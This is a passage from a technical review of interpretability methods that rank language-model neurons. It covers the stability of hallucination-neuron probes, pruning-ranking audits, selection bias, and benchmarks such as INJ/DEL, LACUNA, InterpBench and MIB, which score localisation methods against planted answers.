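The neurons Cavus and colleagues selected overlapped only partly when the dataset changed. For Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons (an overlap of 0.29), TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Three of Gemma's TriviaQA neurons also appeared among MedGemma's BioASQ neurons. The nonzero overlaps are statistically significant against random draws from 348,160 neurons, but this test is easy to pass, since even one shared neuron gives p = 0.0001.

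The probes transferred between datasets better than the selection of neurons did. A probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although a probe trained on BioASQ used none of the same neurons. The BioASQ probe reached an AUC of 0.646 on NQ-Open. It still scored hallucinations above correct answers more often than not, but at its original cut-off it classified them no better than guessing.

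Probes can also transfer poorly between domains. Vaddi and Vaddi trained H-neuron probes for five models in six domains: trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. The average AUC was 0.783 on held-out questions from the same domain and 0.563 on other domains. One probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements, so it ranked pairs of examples wrongly far more often than correctly. Transfer was best between law and science, with AUCs of 0.698 and 0.722 in the two directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the two domains share a kind of reasoning, but both datasets are multiple-choice tests, and the shared format could also explain the result.

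They also retrained every probe with five random seeds and found an average overlap of 0.467 between the selections. They took this to confirm that the neurons "reflect genuine signal", while Cavus and colleagues treated nearly the same value, 0.47, as a warning. Both readings are right, because the overlap is much higher than chance would produce but much too low to indicate a fixed set of neurons. It is also lower than one would expect from a change of seed. The L1 objective is convex, so the seed should matter only if several solutions tie, the solver stops early, or the seed also changes how the data are split.

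### Stable rankings that fail

Choosing the ranking method whose results change least is unsafe, as the audit of neuron rows by Eswar and colleagues shows. They computed each ranking from 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 passages of text, with each set containing the smaller ones. The table compares the rankings from 8 and 128 passages for LLaMA-3.1-8B and gives the perplexity after zeroing the 30% of rows that the full ranking places lowest.

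| Ranking | Rank correlation | Overlap of the lowest 30% | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.981 | 360,000 |
| MeanActivation | 0.994 | 0.934 | 140,000 |
| IG | 0.965 | 0.756 | 98 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 0.727 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.635 | 830 |

Removing the rows that the two most stable rankings rank as least important destroys the model. LRP is the least stable ranking, but even with 8 passages its perplexity was 1,092, less than a hundredth of MeanActivation's with 128. The rankings split into the same two groups on Qwen3-8B.

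Eswar and colleagues explain that the most stable rankings are those "least anchored in the data". New text affects Wanda's scores only through the typical sizes of the inputs. All rows of a matrix receive the same inputs, so their scores change in similar ways and the order stays almost the same. Magnitude uses no data, so its ranking is perfectly stable, but its perplexity is above a million. Probeless is just as stable in the four-neuron network, where it ranks the unused n2 first in every sample that contains both classes.

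In these results, a less stable ranking is not always better at finding dispensable rows. Among the three attribution rankings, LRP is the least stable and the worst at this, while Consensus is less stable than IG but better.

Overlap also fails to predict how well a ranking will work when the corpus changes. When Eswar and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia passages with general web text, LRP's lowest 30% had an overlap of 0.65 with the original selection, and perplexity on Wikipedia improved from 830 to 732. IG's overlap was higher, at 0.77, but its perplexity rose from 98 to 206. Researchers who care about the effect of removing rows should therefore measure how stable that effect is, not only how stable the list is.

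### Choosing and scoring on the same data

A score is inflated if the experimenter uses the same examples to find the best neuron and to report how good it is, because the top neuron among many ranks first partly by chance. A common measure of how well a neuron separates a concept from everything else is d′, the difference between the neuron's two class means divided by its standard deviation. If 10,000 neurons contain only noise and are scored on ten examples of the concept and ten without it, the highest d′ will typically be about 2, but that neuron's expected d′ on new examples is zero.

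Wu and colleagues measured how much a neuron's score is inflated when it is computed on the same data used to choose the neuron. In one representative model from their 17-model study, the most selective single neurons had a d′ of about 6 on that data and about 2 on held-out data. For several concepts, the held-out d′ was below the baseline from pseudo-concepts. They therefore choose every neuron, direction and setting on one part of the data and score it on another.

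The rule applies to tuning as well as selection. Gao and colleagues chose the strength of their L1 penalty using the sum of accuracy on held-out examples and the model's TriviaQA performance with the H-neurons suppressed. Including TriviaQA performance in that sum favors neurons whose suppression does little harm to it. Good TriviaQA performance after suppression is therefore partly a result of the search, and can't serve as independent evidence that the neurons are specific to hallucination.

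Held-out scoring and stability checks detect different errors. In the standardised four-neuron network, an L1 probe may switch between n1 and n2 from sample to sample, yet it scores 100% on held-out data each time. A noise neuron can rank first in most bootstrap samples, because they all reuse the examples that made it rank highly, and then fail on new examples.

### Claims that need stability

A set of neurons can suffice to detect hallucinations even if another set works equally well, so a claim of sufficiency doesn't require stability. The claim should be tested for accuracy on held-out data, including data from any domain where someone plans to use the detector. A claim that changing the neurons controls a behaviour doesn't require a unique set either, but it should be tested against changing random neurons on held-out prompts.

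To claim that a behaviour is located in particular neurons, a study needs a stable selection. The H-neurons do not support that claim, because resampling the same questions replaces a fifth to two fifths of them. A selection that recurred in nearly every resample and on every dataset would be stable enough, but the claim would still need an intervention, as Wanda and MeanActivation show.

The weaker claim that the information lies in a group of correlated neurons can hold even when the selections are unstable. To test it, one could count two selected neurons as a match if their activations are strongly correlated, so that selecting n1 in one sample and n2 in the next no longer counts as a disagreement. This would measure the stability of the signal instead of the list. It would also group a neuron that the network uses with one that it does not use, and only changing the two separately can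 distinguish them.

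## Benchmarks with planted answers and shared test suites

A trained network doesn't come with a known correct ranking of its neurons, so the tests described so far judge a ranking indirectly, for example by its effects or its agreement with other rankings. Some researchers instead create a known answer by forcing a network to store something in neurons they have chosen, or by training it to carry out a known algorithm. They then check whether a method finds the right parts.

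The four-neuron network is a small example, since its formula shows which neurons matter. The score in the table is AUC, with the neurons in the key as positives and ties counted as half.

| Ranking | Key: neurons that affect y (n1, n3, n4) | Key: neurons that predict z alone (n1, n2) |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0 | 1 |
| Linear, L2 penalty | 0 | 1 |
| Linear, L1 penalty | 0 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 0.17 | 1 |
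| Attribution | 1 | 0.25 |

Attribution scores best against the first answer key and worst against the second. A planted answer therefore tests a ranking only on the relation that the experimenters planted, which is use in most of the benchmarks below.

### Writing a text into chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built two benchmarks for methods that look for the neurons behind a memorised text. The first, INJ, injects 156 sentences that define things which became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1% or 1% of its feed-forward neurons at random, and fine-tuned only the outgoing weights of those neurons until the model could reproduce the sentence.

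A method has to name the top k% of neurons in every layer, and its score is

Recall = |planted neurons ∩ named neurons| / |planted neurons|

Naming 0.5% of the neurons at random gives a recall of about 0.5%. The benchmark compared five methods:

- **Activations** is a simple score from earlier work.
- **IG** is the integrated-gradients attribution from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*.
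- **Zero-Out** zeroes one neuron at a time and records the effect on the text.
- **Slimming** and **Hard Concrete**, adapted from methods for shrinking networks, learn a mask over all the neurons at once. Hard Concrete minimises the loss on the text plus λ times a penalty on the number of neurons left on, then ranks neurons by their learned mask values.

All five methods did far better than random selection on all four models, and the two mask methods did best. When 0.1% of the neurons were planted and Hard Concrete selected 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of the four models.

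Every method had higher recall when 0.1% of neurons were planted than when 1% were. Chang and colleagues suggest that the text is more concentrated in the smaller set. They also acknowledge that the model may not need every neuron it was allowed to change. The answer key still includes any neurons that contribute nothing, so recall below 100% can be a fault of the key rather than the method.

The answer key records where training changed the outgoing weights, so the test concerns what neurons contribute to the output, not what can be read from their activations. It is also a weak test of how well a method chooses between layers, because each method selects the same share of neurons in every layer. When methods could choose freely across layers, recall was lower overall.

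### Deleting a text the model already knows

The second benchmark, DEL, is a deletion test on texts that unmodified models memorised during their original training. Given the start of a text, the model predicts the remaining tokens, and accuracy is the share it predicts correctly. The table shows how many percentage points this accuracy drops after zeroing the named neurons, which make up 0.5% of each layer. "Others" means other memorised texts, which a precise method should leave intact.

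| Method | GPT2-XL, target | GPT2-XL, others | Pythia 2.8B, target | Pythia 2.8B, others | Pythia 6.9B, target | Pythia 6.9B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 53.2 | 10.5 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 45.1 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 | 4.8 | 25.9 | 2.5 | – | – |
| IG | 40.8 | 3.4 | 30.3 | 2.1 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 25.5 | 6.1 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
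| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The mask methods erase the most, and IG does the least damage to other texts, partly because it erases less of the target. With 0.1% of the neurons, Hard Concrete lowers accuracy on the target by 34.6, 29.0 and 29.2 points in the three models, and on other texts by 2.4, 3.7 and 3.8 points. IG needs five times as many neurons for a similar effect on the target. With that many, it is more precise than Hard Concrete in Pythia 2.8B but slightly less precise in the other two models.

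Some of the damage to other texts fell on related ones. Deleting the neurons for one postal address also hurt other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either Hard Concrete picks neurons imprecisely or the model uses the same neurons for related texts. The benchmark can't distinguish the two because it has no answer key.

Zero-Out never came first, even though it is a leave-one-out method and uses the same replacement value as the deletion test. This counts against the argument by Ju and colleagues that a deletion test only measures similarity to leave-one-out. The effect of deleting many neurons together evidently differs from what deleting each one separately would suggest.

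Chang and colleagues report that the two benchmarks rank the methods in the same order. This holds for the broad groups, with the mask methods ahead of IG and Zero-Out, and Activations usually last. The mask methods beat IG by a statistically significant margin in 47 of 48 comparisons on INJ and 11 of 12 on DEL. The finer order is less consistent. On INJ with 0.1% of the neurons planted, Activations beats IG in both Pythia models, but IG erases more on DEL. Zero-Out beats IG on DEL in GPT2-XL but loses to it in Pythia 2.8B.

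The agreement on the leading group is still good evidence because the benchmarks have different weaknesses. The mask methods might have won on DEL because they learn by switching neurons off, which is also what DEL does. But they also win on INJ, which compares their choices with an answer key and involves no intervention.

### Planted memories and natural ones

INJ plants one sentence in a selected set of weights while keeping all other weights fixed. Ordinary training does not restrict updates this way, and later studies suggest that the memories it produces are harder to separate from the rest of the network.

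Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained models on short children's stories, with 100 items repeated 128 times each. The repeated items were ordinary stories in one condition and stories with strings of random tokens attached in the other. They then located neurons with a pruning method and with integrated gradients, and removed them. Integrated gradients worked very well on the random strings but much less well on the ordinary stories. Removing the neurons found by either method also harmed the model's general ability more when the repeated items were ordinary. A benchmark that plants random strings would therefore make localisation look easier than it is for natural text.

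In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues let the repeated texts update only a reserved group of neurons and all other texts update only the rest. Removing the reserved neurons still damaged general ability, increasingly so as training went on, because the other neurons had come to depend on them. So a method can find exactly the planted neurons and still look imprecise in a deletion test.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf et al., 2026) followed memorised texts through the training of Pythia models. When the models had memorised a text after more than five repetitions, updates from other training data kept working against that memorisation, so the text had to be repeated to stay memorised. INJ adds its sentences after training, so they are never subject to these opposing updates. Natural memories can still be located,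 since Eichin and colleagues removed them from the final model by changing a small set of influential parameters, mostly in the lower layers.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) combined planting with ordinary training by further training two OLMo models (1 and 7 billion parameters) on a mixture of general text and the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups. Text about each group could update only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights, while general text updated all the weights. A classifier trained to detect the planting from the weights did little better than guessing (an F1 of 0.485 against 0.438), so the planting left no obvious trace for a method to exploit.

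They used this key to grade methods for making a model forget data. The score is an AUC that measures how well a method's weight changes separate the planted weights from the others. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, while an oracle given the key scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well as the oracle did. Changing a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a method has changed the place where the network stores the information. This benchmark grades edits to single weights, so grading a neuron ranking would require an extra step, such as adding up each neuron's weights.

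Boglioni and colleagues also explain that the answer key must exist before anyone searches for it, because if an attribution method supplies the "true" locations, the benchmark measures only agreement with that method. Neely and colleagues raised the same objection to comparing explanations with each other.

Hard Concrete also ranked first among only five methods. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* found that most earlier strategies for removing memorised data, including Chang and colleagues' approach, trade speed against effectiveness. The paper's own method, Balanced Subnet, did better on several measures.

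### Networks trained to follow a known algorithm

The other method is to plant a whole computation. *InterpBench* (2024) contains 86 small transformers, each trained to carry out a known algorithm with a known circuit, which is the set of components and connections that a network uses for a task. The algorithms come from Tracr, a program that compiles code into transformer weights. Because compiled weights look nothing like trained ones, *InterpBench* uses newly trained networks instead. During training, swapping an activation between two inputs has to change the output exactly as swapping the corresponding variable would change the algorithm's output. Components outside the circuit must have no effect.

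The answer key lists connections, so a method gets credit for identifying which component passes information to which, but not for choosing the right neurons within a component. In a comparison on these networks, ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, did much better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask. ACDC's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of attribution with integrated gradients.

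These networks test whether a method finds the neurons a network uses. They are simpler than a language model because each has only one task and training has suppressed everything outside the circuit. *InterpBench* argues that this simplicity is a strength, because a method that fails on such easy cases won't be faithful on large models. The exact patching results described below cast doubt on this argument.

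### How the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores a ranking

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on ordinary trained models, using the same tasks and inputs for every method and a public leaderboard. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks in the circuit track are completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

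Entrants can submit an importance score for every connection or neuron. The benchmark sorts the scores and keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. It replaces everything else with activations from a paired counterfactual input, which makes it a retention test. Let m be the difference between the model's scores for the right answer and the counterfactual one. The faithfulness f of a kept set puts m on the same scale that Arora and colleagues used, from 0 for the result with everything replaced to 1 for the intact model's result. Two areas summarise the curve of f against the share k of the network kept:

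CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better. CPR can exceed 1 because a kept set that leaves out parts working against the right answer may favour that answer more strongly than the whole model does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is best at 0 and penalises any departure from the whole model's behaviour. The baselines keep the parts with the highest scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

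In the four-neuron network, let m be the output multiplied by z. It is 2 for the intact network and −2 when every neuron takes its value from a partner input with the opposite concept. The partner's coin can be the same or different:

| Order of the neurons | CPR, partner has the same coin | CPR, partner has the opposite coin |
|---|---|---|
| n1, n4, n3, n2 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| n1, n3, n4, n2 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
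| n2, n1, n4, n3 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| n2, n1, n3, n4 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Random, average over all orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two orders come from attribution, with ties broken differently, and the next two come from Probeless. Attribution performs best whichever partner the experimenter chooses, and Probeless never does better than random. But the choice of partner determines whether n3 or n4 counts as important.

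The name task has the same feature. One prompt says that Nick and John were at a car dealership and ends with "Nick offered a nail to", so the right answer is "John". The counterfactual changes only the second "Nick", to "Bob". Neurons that carry the first two names have the same values in both versions until the sentences diverge, so replacing those values before that point has no effect and the neurons get no credit in the test. A counterfactual with entirely new names would define a different task. Mueller and colleagues fix the pairs so that all entrants at least face the same task.

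The benchmark measures the size of a set in connections, so that sets of neurons can be compared with sets of connections. If a component has d neurons, keeping one of them counts as keeping 1/d of each of the component's outgoing connections. For a component with 768 neurons and 200 outgoing connections, one neuron counts as 200/768, or about 0.26, connections. Keeping all 768 neurons counts as 200 connections, whereas a method that scores connections can keep only the one it needs, which counts as 1.

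CPR and CMD depend mostly on large sets. With straight lines between the measured sizes, f at 50% has a weight of 0.40 in CPR and f at 20% has a weight of 0.20. The six sizes up to 5% have a combined weight of 0.07, and those up to 1% have 0.014. The full network, where f is always 1, contributes 0.25. A ranking that restores nothing until the whole network is back therefore gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, close to the benchmark's random scores. Since the choice of neurons matters most in small sets, the curve itself is a better basis for comparing neuron rankings than its area.

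### Results for neurons

The benchmark's published baselines include two neuron rankings, both based on attribution. The simpler one scores a neuron by

(a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

where a is its activation and a′ its activation on the counterfactual input. The other is integrated gradients, starting from a′ instead of zero. It has the lower, and so better, CMD in 10 of the 11 combinations of task and model. The benchmark's own planted circuit gives the same verdict, with an AUC of 0.62 for integrated gradients and 0.30 for the simpler score. For these two rankings, then, the standards agree. There are no scores for Linear, Gaussian or Probeless.

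The next table compares the integrated-gradients ranking of neurons with a similar ranking of connections:

| Task and model | CMD, neurons | CMD, connections | CPR, neurons | CPR, connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 1.85 |
| Names, Llama-3.1 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 2.08 |
| Colours, Gemma-2 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| Colours, Llama-3.1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 1.87 | 1.05 |
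| Easy science, Gemma-2 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Easy science, Llama-3.1 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 1.04 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that sets of neurons do poorly on both measures, probably because each neuron adds so many connections. They do poorly on CMD in all 11 combinations, but on CPR they have the best score of any method on the colour questions for both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. The public test set has only 50 of these questions, so the small lead in Gemma-2 is uncertain. On the science questions in Llama-3.1, this ranking has a CPR of 0.26, the same as random.

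When a neuron is kept, the benchmark counts its paths to every later component toward size, including paths that aren't needed. The gap between neurons and connections therefore doesn't show that neurons are the wrong unit. Comparisons between two neuron rankings don't have this problem, since the extra paths are counted for both.

### A method that passes one standard and fails the other

Exact patching replaces one connection's activation with its counterfactual value, measures the change in m, and repeats this for every connection. It directly measures the effect that attribution only estimates, so it should do at least as well. The table compares it with other methods on the name task and on a planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues planted the circuit by training a six-layer network to solve the same task in a known way.

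| Method | CMD on GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD on Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | AUC on the planted circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution, counterfactual values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Attribution, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Attribution, integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

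Exact patching scores best on GPT-2 but worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow, and it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. They also note that a learned mask, which considers many connections at once, was not the best method either.

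Neither explanation is sufficient, and the cause of the failure is still unknown. Too few examples would add noise, which moves an AUC towards 0.5, but an AUC of 0.28 means that connections in the circuit usually rank below those outside it. Attribution also scores each connection separately, yet it reaches 0.73.

The result also undermines the argument that a method which fails on a small planted network will fail on a real one. Either exact patching works on GPT-2 despite failing the easier test, or its score on GPT-2 is misleading. We can't use the benchmark to tell which is true because GPT-2 has no answer key.

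The two attribution rows show how much a method gains by using the same replacement values as the test. On GPT-2, attribution scores 0.03 with counterfactual values and 0.29 with average values, where lower is better. Mueller and colleagues expected this large difference because the evaluation also uses counterfactual values. On the planted circuit, which is scored against an answer key, average values are slightly ahead, at 0.78 against 0.73, where higher is better. That gap is too small to favour average values, since the random score differs from its expected 0.5 by more, but there is no sign of the large advantage that counterfactual values have on GPT-2.

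The four-neuron network shows where such an advantage comes from. When partners have the same coin, a − a′ is zero for n3, so attribution ranks n1 and n4 first. This ranking gets the highest possible CPR, 0.75, if the test uses the same partners, but not if it uses partners with the opposite coin.

### The 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used this benchmark with its private test data. Four teams entered ten methods. Eight of these, from three teams, were for the circuit track. They scored connections or whole paths through the network, so they are relevant to neuron rankings only by analogy.

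The highest CPR scores came from an ensemble that averaged three attribution methods with a learned mask. On the name task, it scored 2.43 in GPT-2 and 1.88 in Qwen-2.5. The best baselines on the private test data scored 2.39 and 1.73, so the gains were 0.04 and 0.15. The report lists the best baseline scores as 2.30 and 1.63, which match Mueller and colleagues' scores for the public test data. In GPT-2, the ensemble improved more clearly on its own attribution methods, the best of which scored 1.89. On CMD, it didn't improve on those methods in either model.

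Averaging two rankings can help even when the second adds no information. In the audit by Eswar and colleagues, averaging one ranking with randomly shuffled positions gave most of the benefit of averaging it with a second real ranking. Arad and colleagues report no such control, so it is unclear how much of the ensemble's gain comes from combining different information.

To improve its selection, another team recomputed the attribution scores on bootstrap samples and dropped connections whose scores changed sign. This method had a CMD of 0.04 or less on the name task in all four models, but 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, where the best baselines scored 0.12. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric. They have left the leaderboard open to new entries.

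### Changing one attribute and sparing the others

The benchmark's second track is closer to the original question of which neurons carry a concept. It replaces part of a hidden vector with its value from another input and checks whether the output changes as it would if that part carried only the concept. The score is the share of cases in which the model gives the expected answer.

The track includes RAVEL, a test by Huang and colleagues about the country, continent and language of cities. Suppose a ranking has picked neurons for the continent, and the experimenter replaces their values for Paris with those for Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia" when asked for the continent of Paris, but still answer "French" when asked for the language. Half of the prompts ask about the target attribute and half about another one, so an intervention that changes nothing scores about 50%. Swapping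 the whole vector scores no higher, because it changes every attribute.

Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to swap. One learns a mask over plain neurons. Another learns a mask over the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the hidden vector as many features of which only a few are active at a time. A third, distributed alignment search, trains new directions in the vector space for the purpose. These are the percentages of expected answers, averaged over layers:

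| What is swapped | Gemma-2, continent | Gemma-2, country | Gemma-2, language | Llama-3.1, continent | Llama-3.1, country | Llama-3.1, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directions | 75 | 57 | 62 | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Plain neurons | 66 | 53 | 54 | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Autoencoder features | 64 | 49 | 53 | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Whole vector | 48 | 49 | 45 | 53 | 47 | 47 |

Plain neurons beat autoencoder features in all six columns and in all ten comparisons on the track's other tasks that report both. With the best layer for each method instead of the average, neurons are ahead in 13 of the 16 comparisons and behind by one point in the other three. Trained directions usually do better than neurons, which suggests that the concepts don't correspond exactly to individual neurons. For the country, the neurons' 53% is barely better than doing nothing, although in the best layer it rises to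 65% in Gemma-2 and 59% in Llama-3.1.

The track tests whether the model uses the encoded information, and it is stricter than most deletion tests because damaging other attributes lowers the score. But these masks and directions are trained on the same kind of swap that the test performs, so a ranking made another way would start at a disadvantage. The score also doesn't depend on how many neurons the mask selects, so a fair test of rankings would swap the top k neurons from each ranking and report results for several values of k.

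The shared task's other two entries, both from one team, added non-linear functions to the training of directions. They raised the average for continents in Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84% and 83%. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible transformation can find variables that the model doesn't have, just as a flexible probe can memorise labels. This risk doesn't apply to plain neurons, which involve no learned transformation, although a mask can still overfit its training examples.

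SAEBench, a suite by Karvonen and colleagues, is narrower because it evaluates only sparse autoencoders. One of its tests trains k-sparse probes on autoencoder features, which measures encoding. Another removes the features chosen for one class and checks whether probes lose accuracy on that class but not on others. This second test is an intervention, but it also measures encoding because its score comes from probes and not from the model's output. Both tests would work with neurons in place of features, but a ranking could score well on them by selecting neurons that the model never uses, such as n2.
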